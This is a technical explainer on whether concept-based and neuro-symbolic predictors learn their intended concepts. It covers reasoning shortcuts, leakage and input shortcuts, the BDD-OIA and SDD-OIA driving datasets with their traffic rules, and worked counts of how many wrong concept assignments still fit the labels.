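# Do concept-based predictors learn the intended concepts? Evidence from driving scenes labelled by rules

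## Concept-based predictors and the ways their concepts can go wrong

A concept-based predictor is a machine-learning model that computes its output from named, human-readable properties of the input, called concepts. In a driving model, the input is a camera image, the concepts are true-or-false properties such as "pedestrian present" or "red light present", and the output, called the label, is an action such as stop or go. This design is useful because a person can compare the concepts with the image and see what the action is based on. That works only if "pedestrian present" is true when there is a pedestrian and false when there is none.

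*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a driving scene in which the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A pedestrian is on the road and there is no red light, but the model predicts a red light and no pedestrian. It correctly stops, but its stated reason is false. Because either condition is enough, a model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time it should.

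### Two parts and three families

Most concept-based predictors have two parts. The concept extractor, usually a neural network, maps the image to a value for each concept, and the inference layer maps those values to the label. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the extractor outputs 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light, and the inference layer turns these values into the decision to stop. The main families of models differ in where the inference layer comes from and in which parts are supervised, meaning that people supply the correct answers for them during training.

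In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the inference layer is learned from data and is often a single linear layer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary network into a CBM: resize a layer to have one unit per concept, and add a penalty for wrong concept values. Their training data had labels for both the concepts and the final output. They compared three ways of training the extractor and the inference layer: separately, one after the other with the inference layer trained on the extractor's outputs, and jointly. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the jointly trained CBM misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, against 17.5% for a standard network, and got 3.1% of the concept values wrong. Concept labels on that scale are rare in practice. According to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann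 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, recent versions often take concept labels from pretrained vision-language models or are designed to discover concepts without labels.

A neuro-symbolic predictor replaces the learned inference layer with logical rules, which its developers usually write in advance. For the scene above, the rule set K is "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light". *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language in which a network's outputs become the probabilities of logical facts. The probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of all concept combinations from which the rules yield that label. If the red light has probability 0.9, the pedestrian has probability 0.2 and the two are treated as independent, the probability of stop is the sum of the probabilities for both present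 (0.18), only the red light (0.72) and only the pedestrian (0.02), which is 0.92. The calculation is differentiable, so training can pass an error in the predicted label back through the rules to correct the extractor. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a network this way to recognise handwritten digits, using pairs of digits labelled only with their sum.

Logic Tensor Networks apply fuzzy logic to the same task. Truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1, the words "and", "or" and "not" become arithmetic operations on those degrees, and training rewards concept values that satisfy the rules to a high degree. For the stop rule, the common product version of fuzzy logic also gives 0.92 (0.9 + 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2). A drawback of fuzzy logic, which Marconato and colleagues mention in the 2026 overview, is that two rules with the same logical meaning can have different fuzzy translations. For example, "red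 light or red light" has the same probability as "red light", 0.9, but its fuzzy degree is 0.99. Both systems have the rules from the start and usually train only on the final labels, because annotating the concepts is expensive.

Ordinary neural networks have no concept layer, but an analyst can look for concepts inside them after training. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The analyst collects images that show a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images, then runs both through the network and records the activations at one inner layer. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two groups of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector. The TCAV score for a class, say "zebra", is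 the share of zebra images for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the network's output for "zebra". The network is trained only on final labels, and the concept examples don't change it. Any random set of images also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times. They accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, use TCAV to extract concept predictions from black-box networks so that they can evaluate all three families on the same tasks.

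A concept value can be soft, meaning a probability such as 0.9, or hard, meaning 0 or 1. Hard values usually come from rounding soft ones at a threshold. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes soft CBMs, whose inference layer receives the probabilities, from hard CBMs, whose inference layer receives only the rounded values.

### Reasoning shortcuts and the intended semantics

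A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of concepts that still gives the right label on all training data under the given rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally as a case where the extractor fits the training labels as well as any extractor could, yet its concepts differ from the true ones. In the pedestrian scene, a model takes such a shortcut if its "red light" is true whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian and its "pedestrian" is always false.

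| Pedestrian on the road | Red light | Model's "pedestrian" | Model's "red light" | Model's action | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | false | false | go | go |
| no | yes | false | true | stop | stop |
| yes | no | false | true | stop | stop |
| yes | yes | false | true | stop | stop |

These four rows cover every possible combination, so a larger training set adds more images of the same four situations and does not remove the shortcut. Marconato and colleagues also give a formula for the number of wrong assignments that a rule set permits.

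When the inference layer is learned too, the model can also learn the wrong rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines correctness for the concepts and the inference layer together. A model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and renaming, and its inference layer undoes that change before applying the true rule. For example, a driving model with a unit that is on when there is *no* red light can meet this definition if its inference layer stops the car when the unit is off.

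A model that fits the training labels perfectly without learning the intended semantics has a joint reasoning shortcut. In Bortolotti and colleagues' example, a model must tell whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, but no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can reduce each digit to 0 (even) or 1 (odd) and subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct label for every training pair but fails whenever an even digit is followed by an odd one.

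A model may swap two concepts exactly, so that "red light" is true for pedestrians and "pedestrian" is true for red lights. Under this definition, the swap is harmless if the units have not yet been named, because the stop rule treats the two concepts alike and a person can work out afterwards which unit is which. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the rules fix the names beforehand, so the same swap is a reasoning shortcut. The model in the table fails in both cases because it uses a single unit for pedestrians and red lights, and renaming that unit cannot separate them.

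### Leakage

Leakage is information that a concept's predicted value carries beyond what the concept itself means. Suppose a driving model has only one concept, "red light", whose predicted value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When there is no red light, the value is 0.02 on an empty road and 0.30 when a pedestrian is on the road. Both values round to 0, so the concept is correct in both cases. But a learned inference layer can set its cut-off at 0.2 and predict "stop" when there is a pedestrian. Someone who checks the concept would then see "no red light" and could not tell why the model predicted "stop".

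Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this effect experimentally in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained an extractor for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values give no information about whether a digit is odd or even, and guessing is right half the time. An inference layer that received the extractor's probabilities classified 69% of the digits correctly as odd or even. The extractor was trained before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so the task could not have influenced the concepts it learned. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the effect to geometry, because the probability of "is a four" depends on an image's distance from that concept's boundary, and those distances preserve much of the layout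 of the data.

### Input shortcuts

An input shortcut occurs when a model detects a concept from something in the image that merely accompanies it. In another invented case, nearly all pedestrians in the training footage are on zebra crossings, and the extractor's "pedestrian" concept responds to the painted stripes. The concept's values are almost always correct on similar footage, but the model misses a pedestrian on a country road without markings.

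*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes research that points to this fault in CBMs. In one study, maps of the pixels that influence a concept also highlighted background. In another, researchers masked the part of the image containing the concept, and the models still output confident values for it. High concept accuracy does not rule out this fault. Koh and colleagues had already cautioned in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can achieve high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed.

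### How the faults relate

Each of these faults can occur without the others. The model in the table has a reasoning shortcut but uses only hard values, so it has no leakage under the definition in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, which counts only what soft values reveal about the label beyond the hard ones. The model with the values 0.02 and 0.30 leaks although its concept is accurate. The stripe detector can pass hard, nearly always correct values to a correct rule, in which case it has neither a reasoning shortcut nor leakage. Fixing one fault may therefore leave another in place. Concept labels would penalise a "red light" unit that fires for pedestrians, but the digit extractor leaked despite having them.

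There is some disagreement over whether hard values can leak. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), hard CBMs cannot leak by definition, because their extractor learns independently of the task and passes on only zeros and ones. An experiment in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) fits this view. On two datasets whose concepts were designed to be uninformative about the label, a CBM still predicted the label well with soft values, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, with hard values. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, taken together, captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

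The disagreement is largely about how to define leakage. A single zero or one carries little information, but a row of them can narrow down which image the model received, which counts as leakage under a broad definition. The "red light" in the table also leaks under that definition, because it carries information about pedestrians. Only the narrow definition cleanly separates reasoning shortcuts from leakage.

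### What depends on correct concepts

Marconato and colleagues concede in the 2026 overview that a reasoning shortcut does no damage if the only goal is an accurate action that obeys the rules. It becomes harmful when people use the concepts themselves, and Knab and colleagues list such uses (explaining a prediction, correcting it by hand, finding the source of an error) as the main advantages of CBMs.

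The most direct harm is to explanations, because an investigator who asks why the car stopped gets the answer "red light" on a road that has none. Human correction can even make the model's action worse. In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value with the true one and the model recomputes its label. If an operator looking at the pedestrian scene sees no red light and correctly sets that value to false, the rule changes the label from "stop" to "go" with a person on the road, because the model had already set "pedestrian" to false. Koh and colleagues note more generally that interventions are valid only to the extent that the predicted concepts align with the true ones.

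Changing the rules has a similar effect. In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues imagine the same extractor in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the road. When a person is in front of the ambulance, the extractor in the table outputs "red light" but not "pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on.

Formal verification, which uses automated logic to prove that a model satisfies a stated property, has the same problem. An engineer may want to prove that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians, but the proof can only refer to the model's own "pedestrian" value. The extractor in the table never sets that value to true, so the property holds trivially and the proof provides no assurance about people on the road.

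### Why accuracy and names give no warning

Label accuracy cannot reveal a reasoning shortcut, as the probability of 0.92 for "stop" shows. If the two concept values are swapped, so that the pedestrian gets 0.9 and the red light 0.2, the sum is still 0.92. Training by DeepProbLog's method adjusts the extractor only through this sum, so it cannot use the labels to distinguish the correct assignment from the wrong one. Leakage makes label accuracy misleading, because the extra information raises it. An input shortcut does lower accuracy, but only on images where the concept or its accompanying feature appears without the other, and a test set drawn from the same footage as the training set may have few of those.

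Naming a concept does not ensure that the model learns it, either. In a neuro-symbolic model, "pedestrian" is the name of an output unit. If the training data contain only final labels, only the rules connect that unit with actual pedestrians, and they constrain it no further than the correct action requires. Marconato and colleagues suspect that people expect more of the names because in a conventional program a symbol means whatever the programmer makes it mean. In a CBM whose developers supplied no concept labels, the units do not even have names, and users must work out afterwards what each one stands for, which is why Bortolotti and colleagues call such concepts anonymous. Concept labels and TCAV's example images tie a name more closely to its object, but only to the extent that the chosen images represent that object. To find out what a unit has learned, one has to compare its values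 with the true concepts image by image, which requires data such as driving scenes with known concepts and rules.

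## Driving scenes whose labels follow from rules

The driving datasets BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA use the same 21 true-or-false concepts and four actions (forward, stop, left and right). BDD-OIA consists of real dashcam frames that people annotated. SDD-OIA consists of computer-rendered scenes in which a program sets the concepts and fixed traffic rules determine the correct actions from those concepts. Researchers apply the same rules to BDD-OIA, but its annotators did not use them.

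### Real frames annotated by people

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, built BDD-OIA from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. Most driving is uneventful, so they kept only clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. This left 22,924 five-second clips, in varied weather and at different times of day. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, marked which of the four actions were possible in each clip and which of 21 explanations applied. Later researchers use these explanations as concepts. The image for each clip is its last frame, which gives 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

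An annotator could mark several actions for one clip, such as stop and left when the car cannot go on but the left lane is free. Xu and colleagues preferred this to recording what the driver did, because a driver who went straight on may also have been free to turn. Labels taken from the motion sensors in BDD100K classed 6,773 of 11,236 training images as forward and 4,258 as stop, but only 111 as left and 94 as right. In BDD-OIA, by contrast, annotators marked left as possible in about 5,900 frames and right in about 6,500. These two actions cover both turns and lane changes, which Xu and colleagues merged because BDD100K has few opportunities to turn.

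### The traffic rules

The logical rules came later. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the rules for turning and trace the whole rule set to the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues. Bortolotti and colleagues give the rules for forward and stop in the paper on rsbench, their benchmark suite for reasoning shortcuts. In the formulas, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies":

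- green light ∨ follow ∨ clear ⇒ forward
- red light ∨ stop sign ∨ obstacle ⇒ stop
- stop ⇒ ¬forward
- (left lane ∨ left green light ∨ left follow) ∧ ¬(no left lane ∨ left obstacle ∨ left solid line) ⇒ left
- (right lane ∨ right green light ∨ right follow) ∧ ¬(no right lane ∨ right obstacle ∨ right solid line) ⇒ right

"Follow" means the car can follow the traffic ahead, "left lane" means it is in a left-turn lane, and "left follow" means the car in front is turning left. "Obstacle" covers the concepts car, person, rider and other obstacle. A left turn needs at least one of the three reasons for it and none of the three reasons against it. A single reason is enough for stop.

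Read literally, the formulas do not determine the actions for every scene. A scene with a green light and a pedestrian would require both forward and stop, which the third formula forbids. A scene with none of the nine concepts for forward and stop would require neither action. Marconato and colleagues resolve the conflict for a three-concept version in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, where the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and goes if and only if there is a green light and no reason to stop. Extended to all 21 concepts, this reading makes each action true exactly when its condition holds and gives stop priority over forward.

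The rules also divide the task into three parts. Forward and stop depend on nine concepts, left on six others, and right on the remaining six. Red lights and pedestrians do not appear in the rules for turning, so a scene with a person ahead and a usable lane on the left has the label "stop, left".

### How often each concept occurs

The most frequent concept in BDD-OIA applies to 7,805 frames and the rarest to 150, which is 0.7% of the total. A model that never predicts the rarest concept is still 99.3% accurate on it, so researchers often use the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds, and it is zero if the model finds none of them.

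It is less certain which concepts are rare. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) lists the same 21 numbers as Xu and colleagues in the same order, but it lists the concept names in a different order, so the two papers match some numbers to different concepts.

| Concept | Frames according to Xu and colleagues | Frames according to Hosseini Azad and colleagues |
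|---|---|---|
| Obstacle: car | 233 | 5,381 |
| Obstacle: person | 163 | 1,539 |
| Obstacle: rider | 5,255 | 233 |
| Traffic light (reason to stop) | 5,381 | 5,255 |
| In the left-turn lane | 154 | 666 |
| In the right-turn lane | 6,081 | 885 |
| No lane on the left | 150 | 4,514 |
| No lane on the right | 4,503 | 4,022 |

The 2026 version is more plausible. In city traffic with an average of almost 12 vehicles per frame, cars should block the way more often than cyclists, and left-turn and right-turn lanes should be about equally common. The action counts in the 2020 table also look odd, with 5,064 left turns and 838 lane changes to the left, although Xu and colleagues write that turns are scarce. The names in the 2020 table are probably misaligned with the numbers. Bortolotti and colleagues give every concept the same count as Xu and colleagues, so their table probably repeats the error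 and does not confirm the older version. Only a recount from the annotation files would establish which version is correct.

Under either version, the count for "person" shows that the concepts cover only some of what is visible. The average frame contains eight pedestrians, yet annotators marked a person as an obstacle in at most 1,539 frames, or 7%. Xu and colleagues wanted only objects that affect the driving decision, which excludes people walking along the pavement. In BDD-OIA, "person" therefore means something like "a person who is a reason to stop", and an extractor that detects every pedestrian would score badly on it.

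### How the SDD-OIA generator builds a scene

Bortolotti and colleagues created SDD-OIA as a synthetic replacement for BDD-OIA because they needed control over which concepts and actions occur together. Their generator works backwards from the actions to the image:

1. It draws the actions from a uniform distribution, so that the dataset is balanced across them.
2. It draws a set of concept values that yields those actions under the rules. For "stop", this could be a red light, a pedestrian or both.
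3. It draws the specific objects that will represent the concepts. The available 3D models include cars, traffic lights, signs, trees and a concrete barrier.
4. It places the objects on a grid that represents a crossroads, in positions that the car's camera can see.
5. It renders the scene with Blender, a 3D graphics program, as a colour image of 469 × 387 pixels.

Only steps 1 to 3 involve random choices, and the chosen objects determine the image. The generator saves each image with a file that lists the actions, all 21 concept values, and each object's position and outline box.

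Starting from the actions helps because choosing the concepts at random would give very unbalanced labels. If the generator set each concept by tossing a fair coin, the car would have to stop in 63 of every 64 scenes, since six concepts call for a stop and the chance that all six are false is 1 in 64. A left turn would be possible in only 7 of 64, because at least one of three reasons in favour must be true (7 in 8) and all three reasons against must be false (1 in 8). A model trained on such scenes could reach 98% accuracy on "stop" without using the image.

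The drawback of balancing the actions is that the frequency of each concept then depends on the generator's settings and not on real traffic. Users can change those settings to make some objects more or less likely. They can also hold out chosen concept combinations from training for an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which covers concept combinations or rules absent from the training set.

The ready-made version of SDD-OIA has 6,820 scenes for training, 1,464 for validation and 1,464 for testing. Another 1,000 scenes form an out-of-distribution test with a changed rule. The training set is less than half the size of BDD-OIA's.

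### Working out one label by hand

Bortolotti and colleagues publish the data file for one scene. Seven of its 21 concepts are true: green light, clear, left green light, no left lane, right lane, right green light and right follow.

 The other 14 are false. The actions follow in four steps:

- **Stop:** there is no red light, stop sign, car, person, rider or other obstacle, so stop is false.
- **Forward:** the light is green and the road is clear, and nothing requires a stop, so forward is true.
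- **Left:** the light allows a left turn, but there is no lane on the left, so left is false.
- **Right:** all three reasons in favour are true and all three reasons against are false, so right is true.

The file gives the label as 0, 1, 0, 1, which matches the derivation if the actions are ordered stop, forward, left, right. Bortolotti and colleagues use this order in their first example, but elsewhere in the paper they list "forward" first. The label would then mean "stop and right", which contradicts the rules, so it is worth checking the order before using the data.

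### Two guarantees

Bortolotti and colleagues designed the generator to guarantee invertibility and determinism. Invertibility means that no image could have come from two different sets of concept values. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a lorry would violate it, because the image would look the same without the pedestrian. Determinism means that two scenes with the same concept values always have the same correct actions.

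Given both guarantees, a model that has the true concepts and the true rules gets every label right. If a model predicts a wrong concept, the cause cannot be a hidden object or an inconsistent label. The concept may still be hard to detect, since a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels in a small image.

The guarantees also simplify the theory. In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that, if both hold, a model that labels every image correctly also gives the right label for every combination of true concepts. Because the image and the concepts each determine the label, researchers lose no information about the label by reasoning about concepts instead of pixels. They can then describe a reasoning shortcut as a table that maps true concepts to predicted ones. The same paper shows that if a shortcut with hard concept values is optimal for DeepProbLog, it is also optimal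 for Logic Tensor Networks.

### Why human annotations fall short of them

Invertibility may fail in BDD-OIA because the workers annotated clips, while models receive only the last frame. Whether the car in front is turning may be obvious in a five-second clip but unclear in a still image. Vehicles and pedestrians also hide one another in crowded streets.

Some annotations are missing or wrong. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a cleaned version of BDD-OIA that excludes duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations. It reports 11,300 remaining images, about half the original number, but the removed images include duplicates, whose labels may be correct. Hosseini Azad and colleagues present a frame that annotators marked "turn right" although snow, a pavement and a person leave no lane on that side. They picked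 such frames to demonstrate that their model was right and the annotators wrong, so the examples show that errors exist but not how common they are.

Human labels can also conflict with the rules. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) illustrates the label format with an example in which both forward and slowing down are possible. Under the rule that stop excludes forward, no set of concepts yields that label, so a predictor that follows the rules must get the frame wrong. Such frames may be rare. Xu and colleagues count 12,491 frames with forward and 10,432 with stop. The total is one fewer than the number of clips, as one would expect if nearly every frame had exactly one of the two.

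In the BEARS paper, Marconato and colleagues describe BDD-OIA as a task with deterministic rules, whereas Bortolotti and colleagues exclude it from their shortcut counts because it does not meet the technical assumptions. These positions are compatible because the rules can be deterministic even though the annotators did not follow them.

### The emergency test

The 1,000 OOD scenes in SDD-OIA turn the ambulance example into a test. The concepts keep their meaning, but in an emergency the vehicle may cross a red light. Bortolotti and colleagues express this with a new variable, "emergency", that selects between two rules. The printed formula contains a slip: it has "not emergency" as the condition for both the original rule and the alternative one, and the project page of *rsbench* repeats it. Taken literally, both rules would apply in ordinary traffic and neither in an emergency. The intended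 formula is:

(¬emergency ⇒ original rule for stop) ∧ (emergency ⇒ alternative rule for stop)

The alternative rule presumably drops the red light from the reasons to stop and keeps the obstacles. The paper applies the same construction to left and right, but the formula does not show what changes in those cases.

An extractor that classifies pedestrians as red lights leads to the right action label under the original rule but the wrong one under the changed rule for emergencies. The concept error therefore shows up as a wrong action only when the rule changes.

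The test detects a concept error only if the error changes the label under the new rule. An extractor that confuses pedestrians with cyclists still passes, because both remain reasons to stop. The result is also harder to interpret for models with a learned inference layer. Researchers can replace the rules in a neuro-symbolic predictor, but a concept bottleneck model has no written rules to replace. If it fails, its concepts may be wrong, or its inference layer may still apply the old rule.

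### What rule labels cannot supply

The most obvious gap in SDD-OIA is realism. It shows one kind of crossroads with a few simple 3D models, whereas real footage has glare, rain, dirt on the lens and objects the designers did not anticipate. Xu and colleagues note that driving systems trained on synthetic data tend to do worse in the real world. A model that learns the right concepts from rendered scenes may still fail to recognise them on a road, and real footage may contain misleading cues that the generator never produces.

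Rule labels also give vague concepts a sharp boundary. The data file marks "clear" as either true or false, but reasonable people will disagree about how far away the next car must be before a real road counts as clear. A high concept score on SDD-OIA shows agreement with the generator's definition, which may differ from the one a driver or an accident investigator would use.

Finally, the generator assigns every scene a single correct answer, which leaves no room for disputed cases. The 21 concepts include red and green lights but not amber, at which an experienced driver may brake or continue depending on speed and distance. A pedestrian who stands at the kerb looking at a phone may or may not be about to cross. Human annotators can disagree about such scenes, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain a model should be.

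## How many wrong concept assignments fit the labels

If a dataset's concepts and rules are exact, researchers can calculate before training any model how many wrong concept assignments would fit its labels. They treat a trained extractor as a table that lists the combination of concepts it outputs for each true combination. They then count the wrong tables that still yield the correct label for every training example, each of which is a reasoning shortcut.

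### The map from true to learned concepts

Let g be the true concept values of a scene and c the values the extractor outputs. For the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", g has two entries, so a scene with a pedestrian and no red light has g = (1, 0). The function β* applies the true rule, so it maps (0, 0) to "go" and the other three combinations to "stop".

The map α takes the true concepts g to the extracted concepts c. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) define α(g) as the average of the extractor's output over all images with true concepts g. If the extractor outputs "red light only" for every scene with just a pedestrian, α(1, 0) = (0, 1). If it makes this mistake only at night, and half of those scenes are at night, α(1, 0) splits evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0). A map without such splits is deterministic, and only deterministic maps can be counted.

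A perfect extractor gives the identity map, α(g) = g. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues defines a reasoning shortcut as a map that differs from the identity but satisfies β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data.

The calculation rests on two assumptions, which correspond to the two guarantees of the SDD-OIA generator:

- **Invertibility:** there is a function f* such that g = f*(x) for every image x.
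- **Determinism:** there is a function β* such that y = β*(g) for the label y of every scene.

Without invertibility, even the best extractor could fail to reach the identity. Without determinism, there might be no table that fits all the labels. Most of the theory also assumes that the extractor is flexible enough to learn any function from images to concepts.

### Counting the maps for the stop rule

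Two true-or-false concepts have four combinations. A map can send each combination to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 deterministic maps. The combination with neither a pedestrian nor a red light has the label "go", and only the output "neither" leads to "go". The other three combinations have the label "stop", and three outputs lead to "stop". This leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that fit the labels, of which one is the identity and 26 are shortcuts.

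All 26 wrong concept assignments give perfect label accuracy. One is the extractor from the first section, which outputs "red light only" in all three stop scenes. Another swaps the two concepts. A third omits the red light in the scene with both a pedestrian and a red light, but gets every other scene right.

Gaps in the training data allow more wrong assignments. If no training scene has both a pedestrian and a red light, the labels allow any of the four outputs for that combination, and 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 maps fit. Nine of them output "neither" for the missing combination, so the car would drive on despite the pedestrian and the red light. Three of the 35 shortcuts get the concepts right in every training scene and fail only on the missing combination, so checking the concepts on training images would not reveal them.

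More labels, by contrast, reduce the number of wrong concept assignments that fit. Suppose each scene also has the label "may proceed in an emergency", which is true when there is no pedestrian, as in the ambulance example. The table shows which outputs remain possible.

| True scene | Stop label only, all scenes in training | Stop label only, "both" missing from training | Both labels, all scenes in training |
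|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Red light only | red light, pedestrian or both | red light, pedestrian or both | red light |
| Pedestrian only | red light, pedestrian or both | red light, pedestrian or both | pedestrian or both |
| Both | red light, pedestrian or both | any of the four | pedestrian or both |
| Maps that fit | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

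All four maps in the last column detect pedestrians correctly, and they detect red lights correctly when there is no pedestrian. They differ only in whether they output a red light when a pedestrian is present, and neither label depends on that.

The general formula groups the concept combinations by label. If all combinations occur in training, a group of M combinations with the same label contributes a factor of Mᴹ, so the stop rule gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27. In the rsbench paper, Bortolotti and colleagues print this product over individual combinations instead of groups. As printed, the formula gives 1 × 27 × 27 × 27 = 19,683 for the stop rule, although only 256 maps exist. Their formula for incomplete training data has the same error. In the correct version for incomplete data, each combination that occurs in training contributes a factor equal to the size of its group, and each missing combination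 contributes a factor equal to the total number of combinations.

The factor Mᴹ grows very quickly with M. In the driving datasets, nine concepts determine the forward and stop labels, and 504 of their 512 combinations require a stop. If all 504 occurred in training, the number of maps that fit would have more than 1,300 digits. Most of these maps scramble the combinations arbitrarily, and a network is unlikely to learn them, so a more informative count has to restrict which maps are allowed.

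### Counting with a solver

Such restrictions generally rule out a simple formula, and checking the maps one by one soon becomes impossible. There are already 16,777,216 maps for three true-or-false concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore wrote *countrss*, a program in rsbench that turns the problem into one of logic:

1. It represents a map as a grid of zeros and ones. Each entry states whether a true value, such as "pedestrian: yes", leads to a certain predicted value, such as "red light: yes".
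2. It writes a logical formula that forbids a true concept value from leading to two different values of the same predicted concept.
3. For each concept combination in the training data, it adds the condition that the predicted values give the correct label under the rule set K.
4. It passes the formula to a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a logical formula. Each solution is one map that fits the labels.

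For large tasks, *countrss* uses an approximate counter whose result is within a chosen margin of the true number with a chosen probability.

Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrate the program on two rules with three concepts. AND is true if all three concepts are true, and XOR is true if an odd number are. The table's last column shows how many maps fit if any map is allowed.

| Rule | Training data | Count from *countrss* | Count without restrictions |
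|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all 8 combinations | 6 | 823,543 |
| AND | one example, label true | 48 | 2,097,152 |
| AND | one example, label false | 336 | 14,680,064 |
| XOR | all 8 combinations | 24 | 65,536 |
| XOR | one example | 192 | 8,388,608 |

The published counts follow if each learned concept depends on exactly one true concept and no two depend on the same one. There are 3! = 6 ways to pair the learned concepts with the true ones. Within each pair, the learned concept can copy the true value, negate it, always be true or always be false. That allows 6 × 4³ = 384 maps.

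With complete data, AND requires all three learned concepts to be copies, so only the 6 pairings fit. XOR also allows an even number of negations, so 6 × 4 = 24 maps fit. In a single true example of AND, all three concepts are true, so each learned concept must be a copy or always true, and 6 × 2³ = 48 maps fit. A single false example of AND rules out 48 of the 384 maps, so 336 fit. For XOR, half of the 384 maps fit any one example. All these totals include the identity, so the number of shortcuts is always one lower.

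Bortolotti and colleagues' conclusion that XOR is more ambiguous than AND depends on the restrictions. Without them, AND has over twelve times as many maps as XOR. For the stop rule, the restricted count includes only two maps, the identity and the swap. It excludes the extractor from the first section because that extractor's "red light" depends on two true concepts. A low count from *countrss* therefore does not rule out shortcuts that merge concepts.

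Marconato and colleagues explain that without this kind of restriction the formula would have far more variables than current solvers can handle. The restriction is realistic when each concept comes from a separate image, as with handwritten digits, but harder to justify for a driving frame, where one network processes the pedestrian and the traffic light together.

Even the restricted count is large for the full driving rules. The six reasons to stop are interchangeable, which gives 6! = 720 arrangements. The three reasons to go forward are also interchangeable, as are the three reasons for each turn and the three against it. These five groups of three have 3! = 6 arrangements each. If every concept combination occurred in training, 720 × 6⁵ = 5,598,720 maps would fit, and missing combinations can only increase that number. The 6,820 training scenes of SDD-OIA cover at most 0.3% of the 2,097,152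 combinations of 21 concepts.

*countrss* can handle every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, whose human annotations do not guarantee invertibility and determinism. If two frames have the same concepts but different labels, no map fits both and the count is zero. Marconato and colleagues write in the 2026 overview that BDD-OIA satisfies both assumptions. This is true of the simplified three-concept version in their examples but doubtful for the real frames.

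### When the model also learns the rule

In a concept bottleneck model, the inference layer is learned, so training chooses a pair: a map α and a rule β. The pair fits if β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data. Bortolotti and colleagues want two properties from it. Each learned concept should correspond to a single true one, and the predictions should be correct for every combination, including those absent from training. Their definition of the intended semantics secures both:

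- α(g) = ψ(P(g))
- β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

Here P reorders the concepts and ψ renames the values of each concept separately, for example by swapping true and false. P⁻¹ and ψ⁻¹ undo these changes. Two true-or-false concepts can be ordered in 2 ways and their values renamed in 2 × 2 ways, so 8 pairs have the intended semantics.

For the stop rule, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, because a rule assigns "go" or "stop" to each of four combinations. Together with the 256 maps, they form 4,096 pairs. How many fit depends on how many combinations the learned rule assigns to "go":

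| Combinations that mean "go" | Number of rules | Maps that fit each rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 108 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 | 96 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 12 |

The two remaining rules give the same action for every scene and never fit. In total, 216 pairs fit, of which 8 have the intended semantics and 208 are joint reasoning shortcuts. The counting theorem in the 2025 paper gives the number of deterministic joint shortcuts as the number of pairs that fit minus the number with the intended semantics. If the rule is fixed, only the identity is subtracted, which leaves the earlier count of 26.

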